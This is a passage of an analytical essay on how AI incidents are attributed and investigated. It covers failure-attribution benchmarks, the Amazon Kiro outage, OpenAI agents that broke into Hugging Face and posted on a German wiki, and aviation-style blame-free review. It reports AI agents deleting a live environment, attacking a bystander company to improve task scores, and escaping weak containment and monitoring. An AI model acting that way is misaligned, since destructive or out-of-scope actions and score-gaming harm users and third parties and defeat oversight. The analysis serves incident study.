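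*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise warns that an agent is sometimes the wrong unit to blame. It describes checking this by rerunning the same candidate (the thing under test) with a controlled change in the agent, the surrounding software or the environment, and seeing whether the failure still occurs. This takes more work than reading a log, but it can stop people from recording a measurement error as a failure of the model.

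Another approach is to create failures with a known cause. Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark, contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only those that then failed. This avoids disagreements among annotators, but it can leave accidental clues.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports a clue to the error's location in one group of 311 runs. The agent's written reasoning stopped after the inserted error in all but one run. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was therefore right 99.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1, a language model that read the records. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels scored close to 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added more reasoning after the error. A classifier trained on news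 stories could similarly learn that the phrase "rogue AI" predicts the label "AI", and agree with human annotators without examining the cause.

### Which boundaries people apply consistently

| What the classifier decides | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent was responsible | Chen, Wang and colleagues | 0.72 (alpha) |
| Which step was decisive | Chen, Wang and colleagues | 0.64 (alpha) |
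| Which combination of failure categories applies | *Repair or Resample?* | 0.57 (kappa) |
| Whether agents grounded their statements | *The Collaboration Tax* | 0.40 (kappa) |
| Whether progress had stalled | *Repair or Resample?* | 0.37 (kappa) |
| Whether harm crossed a component's boundary | Wunder and colleagues | Below 0.1 (Finn's coefficient, a similar measure) |

The studies used different cases and measures, so small differences in the table mean little, but the broad pattern is informative. People agree most when the record settles much of the question, such as which agent wrote a message. They agree less when they have to judge how much repetition is too much, and least about where one component ends and another begins.

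Participants in the survey of CVSS users also disagreed about whether some website attacks required action by a user. When the victim had to click a malicious link, 76% said the attack did. When the malicious code was stored on an ordinary page and ran when someone visited, only 58% said so, although the official guidance gives the same answer for both. Clicking a particular link is a distinct event, but participants had to decide for themselves whether an ordinary visit counted as user action.

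Classifiers may disagree under any scheme that sorts AI incidents into model, tooling and infrastructure, because those categories rely on boundaries between components, and the prompts and permissions around a model have no natural boundary. They would probably agree more often on "the agent used a credential that allowed deletion" than on "tooling failure", and the more specific description also makes it clear what to change.

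### Agreement from coarse categories

Agreement can be easy to reach when categories are so broad that they convey almost nothing. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that language models could sometimes recognise broad categories of failure but did poorly on the detailed ones. Similarly, naming an agent is easier than naming a step, partly because there are fewer agents than steps.

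Kappa, which adjusts raw agreement for the agreement expected by chance, partly guards against overrating a scheme whose categories are too broad. If every classifier labels every incident "AI system malfunction", raw agreement and chance agreement are both 100%, and kappa is undefined. But two broad categories of similar size could still have a high kappa and be of little use to an engineer.

Scoring with partial credit can also hide the difference between identifying the faulty agents and blaming everyone. Xu and Gao examined Aegis, a benchmark for identifying which agents in a conversation were at fault. With partial credit, blaming every agent scored 49.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set of faulty agents counted, blaming everyone scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

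A scheme therefore also needs a measure of how far a label narrows the search. Suppose a run has 30 steps, six by each of five agents. Naming the right agent narrows the search to six steps, and naming the right step narrows it to one. If a model is right about the agent 82% of the time and about the step 36% of the time, an engineer can check the suggested step first and then the same agent's other five. If both labels are recorded, the engineer still has the more reliable agent label when the step label is wrong.

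A written rule for difficult cases can improve agreement without losing detail, as broader categories would. *Repair or Resample?* added such a rule for stalled progress after its annotators often disagreed about that label. How much error is tolerable also depends on how the label will be used. An engineer can act on a guess that is right a third of the time if checking it takes five minutes. If a label will decide who pays, it should be no more specific than independent classifiers can reproduce, with more detailed explanations listed as possibilities.

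## Labels that move blame, and investigations kept apart from blame

Annotators in an agreement study gain nothing by choosing one label over another. But the first people to name the cause of a real incident often work for the company that built the system or was using it, and they know which causes would cost their employer money.

### Amazon, Kiro and "user error"

In mid-December 2025, a 13-hour AWS outage in mainland China affected Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report*, a senior employee told the newspaper that this outage and a second one were "small but entirely foreseeable".

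Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a role with the wrong permissions, not AI. It said any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It also denied that a second outage had affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

There is a good case for Amazon's label. With narrower permissions, neither an agent nor a careless engineer could have deleted the environment. Permissions are also easier to correct than a model's judgement, and the correction still works after the model changes.

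But the permissions only made the deletion possible. Kiro still chose to delete a system customers were using, and an experienced engineer with the same permissions might well have tried something less drastic. Under the but-for test, both the role and the choice were probably causes. Neither "user error" nor "AI error" covers the decision to let agents work without supervision. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the tools had operator-level permissions and that AWS made peer review mandatory only after the incident.

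Kiro's users were Amazon's own engineers, so the label "user error" moved responsibility within the company, from a product Amazon sells to the staff using it. A prospective customer would worry less about a badly configured role than about an agent that deletes live systems. But Amazon's fix covered more than user error, because mandatory peer review for access to live systems can stop an agent's bad decision as well as a person's mistake.

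Incident databases outside Amazon chose their own labels for the outage. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) describes "unauthorized changes", and the entry attributes the outage to a malfunction, although the engineers had reportedly allowed Kiro to make changes. The AI Incident Database's editors were more careful and filed *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026) under an incident title that describes Kiro only as "reportedly implicated", which is true on either account.

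A similar dispute followed in March 2026, when Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week. One of them kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays a Financial Times report about an internal document for a review meeting. The document at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

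The deletion doesn't prove concealment, since a colleague may have thought the claim was wrong. But anyone who read the first draft would have looked for what the incidents had in common, whereas Amazon publicly called them separate and unrelated. It said only one had involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki. Even that incident, Amazon said, had a cause "unrelated to AI". That is hard to accept if the engineer would not have made the mistake without the advice. Amazon's stronger point is that its systems should not have let one team's mistake spread so far.

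### Was the July break-in an AI story?

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) argues that OpenAI's agents got out because of an ordinary failure of security operations. On this view, the shared repository and login were basic design mistakes. Designers of sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, have long assumed that an attacker will eventually get out, so they add further barriers to limit the damage.

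OpenAI's clean-up was also incomplete. In July, another internal model picked up leftover material for forging administrator credentials, which had stayed readable in Artifactory's cache. Horatau's best point is that much of what looks like alarming ability came from the model and a badly built environment together. A security team that accepts this can start repairs without waiting for advances in AI research.

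Another reason some experts gave for playing down the AI's part was that the models had followed orders. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face*, a forum post from before OpenAI's technical report, quotes Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook: "The model here was doing what it was asked." The post rejects this. ExploitGym's public prompts name a target and require the agent to use a particular vulnerability, so an attack on another company broke both the letter and the spirit of the task. METR later found that many agents recognised Hugging Face as outside their task, which supports the post's view. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also argues that people who play down the misalignment are missing the point.

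The best argument for treating the break-in as an alignment failure is that companies sell agents to do things on the open internet with their customers' passwords. An agent that attacks bystanders to improve its score would be dangerous there, however well isolated its test environment was.

The forum post's conclusion is narrower than its title might suggest. It calls the incident much stronger evidence of poor containment and monitoring than of weak alignment methods, because OpenAI had not disclosed which methods it had applied to these models. OpenAI needs better alignment methods if it applied its usual ones and they failed, but if it deliberately left some out, it needs to stop running such models without effective containment.

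OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in "primarily as a security issue" but now attributes it to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* complains that the company still considers the problem mostly prosaic.

| Label | What an organisation would fix first | What it could overlook |
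|---|---|---|
| Kiro: user error | Permissions and staff training | Whether an agent should delete a live system without asking |
| Kiro: AI error | The agent's judgement; confirmation before deletions | A role that lets any script do the same damage |
| July: security failure | Isolation, credentials, alerts and clean-up | Training that rewards cheating |
| July: alignment failure | Training rewards and the willingness to stop | The shared repository and the forging material left in it |

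OpenAI's labels may also have affected what it disclosed. In September 2026 outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). OpenAI had not told the public. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI said it had treated the episode as misalignment, similar to cases it had already shared, but had handled the Hugging Face break-in with a traditional security response.

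Security teams have an established practice of telling the people affected by an incident, but AI researchers who observe strange behaviour in a model mostly don't. As a result, "misalignment", the label that OpenAI's critics prefer, went with less disclosure in this case. The label may have been more an excuse than a reason, since Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September OpenAI was notifying dozens of third parties and had a new category, "agent spam", for posts on other people's websites.

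### Blaming the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a common pattern after accidents with automated systems. The person nearest the accident takes the blame, despite having had little control over what the system did, and this protects the technology and its makers. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for which many people blamed the operators. A control panel light had misled the operators. It showed that the system had sent a command to close a valve, but the valve was stuck open.

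"User error" in the Kiro case looks like a moral crumple zone if the user was the engineer who assigned a repair to the agent. The label looks fairer if the user was whoever gave the role its permissions, because that person controlled what failed. These may have been different people, and Amazon's label could refer to either.

Experiments give some idea of whom people blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read a short story in which a user and an AI system both contributed to a theft from hacked bank accounts. They rated from 0 to 100 how far each had caused the loss, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen it. The table gives the average ratings for causation.

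| Story | User | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to hack bank accounts | 82 | 62 |
| The user asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| The user asks for money, and the story divides the AI into a language model and a tool | 25 | 69 (model), 78 (tool) |

Participants judged people more harshly than AI systems for the same act. In one version, the AI asked a person to make money, and the person decided to hack the banks. Participants gave that person a score of 93, compared with 80 for an AI that made the same decision.

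Another version added a developer who had skipped security tests before release. The developer scored 82 and the AI 73. Carro and Lagnado report that adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but hardly affected the AI's.

The last row of the table matters most for incident categories. When the story split the AI into a model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, the user's score fell from 51 to 25, although the user had made the same innocent request. If this holds outside the laboratory, an investigator who lists the model and the tool separately will make the user look less responsible than one who writes "the AI", and a company could choose whichever description suits it.

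The drop is large, but it comes from comparing groups that Carro and Lagnado recruited separately, and the stories differed in detail. Participants also read a few clear sentences about a fictional crime and, unlike jurors, didn't discuss them with anyone.

The studies also don't test Elish's idea directly. The people in her cases supervise a machine and fail to correct it in time, while the user in these stories starts the chain of events. Still, participants blamed the AI more than a user who had asked for something innocent, so people don't automatically blame the human. A moral crumple zone may depend on an official account that emphasises the human's mistake, and the company often writes that account.

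### Investigators who don't decide who pays

Aviation deals with this by separating the people who explain an accident from the people who decide punishment or compensation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and states a "probable cause". It can only recommend changes, not fine or prosecute anyone. Federal law (49 U.S.C. 1154(b)) prohibits using any part of the Board's accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages from that accident.

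The bar on use in court covers the Board's analysis but not the underlying facts. Under the NTSB's regulations, litigants may use its factual reports, and its investigators may testify about what they observed but not about their opinions. A victim's lawyer can therefore use the flight data and maintenance records but has to hire an expert to argue what caused the crash. Because its analysis is kept out of court, the Board can publish its best explanation without first meeting a court's standard of proof, and airline staff have less reason to answer its questions as if they were preparing for a trial.

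The NTSB still depends on the companies it investigates. Manufacturers and airlines join its investigations because they know the equipment, while lawyers for victims and insurers may not take part. The Board leads the work and writes the conclusions itself, which limits but doesn't remove the companies' influence.

Serious accidents are too rare to learn everything from, so the United States also collects reports of smaller mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

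The confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976. Its reports go to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish anyone and removes names before it shares a report. The aviation regulator, the FAA, may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the pilot reported within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The program does not prevent an injured passenger from suing.

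"Just culture" applies a similar idea inside an organisation. The psychologist James Reason popularised the term in the 1990s. The safety consultant David Marx later distinguished three kinds of conduct, arguing that managers should support someone who makes an honest mistake, coach someone who has drifted into a risky habit, and punish someone who knowingly ignores a serious danger. Reason also suggested a substitution test, in which managers consider whether a competent colleague with the same training and information would probably have acted the same way. For the on-call staff who let OpenAI's June run continue, the answer depends on what OpenAI had taught them about agents that leave notes for one another.

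There is good evidence that protecting people who report produces more reports. Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report in confidence without punishment. Reports to Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, rose from about 15 to more than 900 in the first year, according to Naviair's Peter Majgård Nørbjerg.

Evidence that more reports lead to fewer accidents is weaker. The NTSB says organisations have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations, and fatal airline crashes have become much rarer. But engines, collision warnings and pilot training improved over the same decades, and nobody compared airlines with and without investigators. The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety. In a 1996 study of hospital nursing units, Amy Edmondson found that the better-led units recorded more drug errors, probably because their nurses were more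 willing to admit them.

### A hospital version for AI

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where colleagues review a death or complication to find out what to change. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose similar reviews for AI systems in health care. These should be "blame-free but not accountability-free", meaning that the reviewers name an owner and a deadline for every repair but do not look for a culprit.

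Reviewers classify each case in four steps. In one example, a doctor asks an AI model about a repeat prescription for a new patient with rheumatoid arthritis.

1. **Trigger.** The patient's records don't say how often she takes methotrexate, and the label on her pill bottle says daily. For this disease, patients should take the drug weekly.
2. **Mechanism.** The model trusts the label and misses a well-known hazard.
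3. **Clinical pathway.** It recommends a daily dose, which could kill her if the doctor accepts it.
4. **Corrective action.** The hospital adds an automatic check on how often patients take methotrexate, and a pharmacist reviews risky repeat prescriptions.

This avoids having to choose between blaming the AI and blaming the doctor. In the Kiro case, it would let Amazon record the broad role, the agent's decision to delete and the missing peer review in one account, with a named person responsible for each repair. Mui and colleagues also treat missing evidence as a finding. If a supplier cannot say which version of the model was running, the hospital records that as a weakness to fix, so the supplier gains less by keeping poor logs.

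The proposal is untested in practice. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications, but these covered only five cases, which Mui and colleagues had created by giving models fictional patients. The reviewers' initials match those of two of the proposal's authors, who would understand their own categories. Mui and colleagues call for trials in real hospitals and acknowledge that reviews achieve little if nobody follows up on the repairs.

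### Victims need the same facts

American hospitals can keep some safety reviews out of lawsuits by conducting them within a system that qualifies under federal law. Mui and colleagues expect that their reviews could qualify, which would encourage staff to speak openly. A patient's lawyer could still get her medical records. But if the hospital had seen the same methotrexate error twice before, a patient trying to show that it should have acted would need to know about those errors, and the clearest discussion of them might be in the protected review.

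A company that investigates itself would gain even more from protection. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's alleged admission that it had repeatedly lost control of agents. If the law barred courts from using a developer's incident reports, developers might admit more, but they could also put damaging facts in a report to keep those facts out of court. The NTSB's protection is easier to justify because the Board does not profit from the product, can demand evidence and publishes its findings. METR's review of the July break-in was less independent because OpenAI had a say in its scope and could redact it.

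GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require independent investigations or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. It proposes independent investigations, along with safe harbours to protect companies that report early and candidly. The two work best together, because without an independent investigator, a safe harbour would reward a company for telling its own version first.

A safe harbour modelled on ASRS could reduce a regulator's fine when a company reports an incident promptly, unless its conduct was reckless. It should not limit victims' claims, and it should require the company to preserve its logs and give the relevant parts to the people it harmed. Courts can already order some disclosure, but only after a victim has learned enough to sue.

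ASRS protects individual workers, which may be the kind of protection AI companies most need. At OpenAI, for example, what some staff knew about the agents' message board did not reach the leaders handling the July response in time. Turri and Dzombak suggest letting development teams report AI incidents anonymously, but anonymity is hard to provide when only a few people at a company can see a particular training run. Turri and Dzombak also note that AI failures tend to depend on a specific system and setting, whereas the same faulty part may be in thousands of aircraft. An AI incident report with enough detail to be useful could therefore identify both the company and the person who wrote it.

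The line between fact and analysis is also less clear for AI than for aircraft. A flight recorder's altitude reading is a fact, and an investigator's view that the crew was confused is an opinion. An agent's written reasoning is a record, but "the agent was trying to fool the scorer" is an interpretation, and METR relied on an AI model to make that judgement. If courts may see only the facts, each side will need its own experts to interpret the logs, which a large developer can afford much more easily than most victims.
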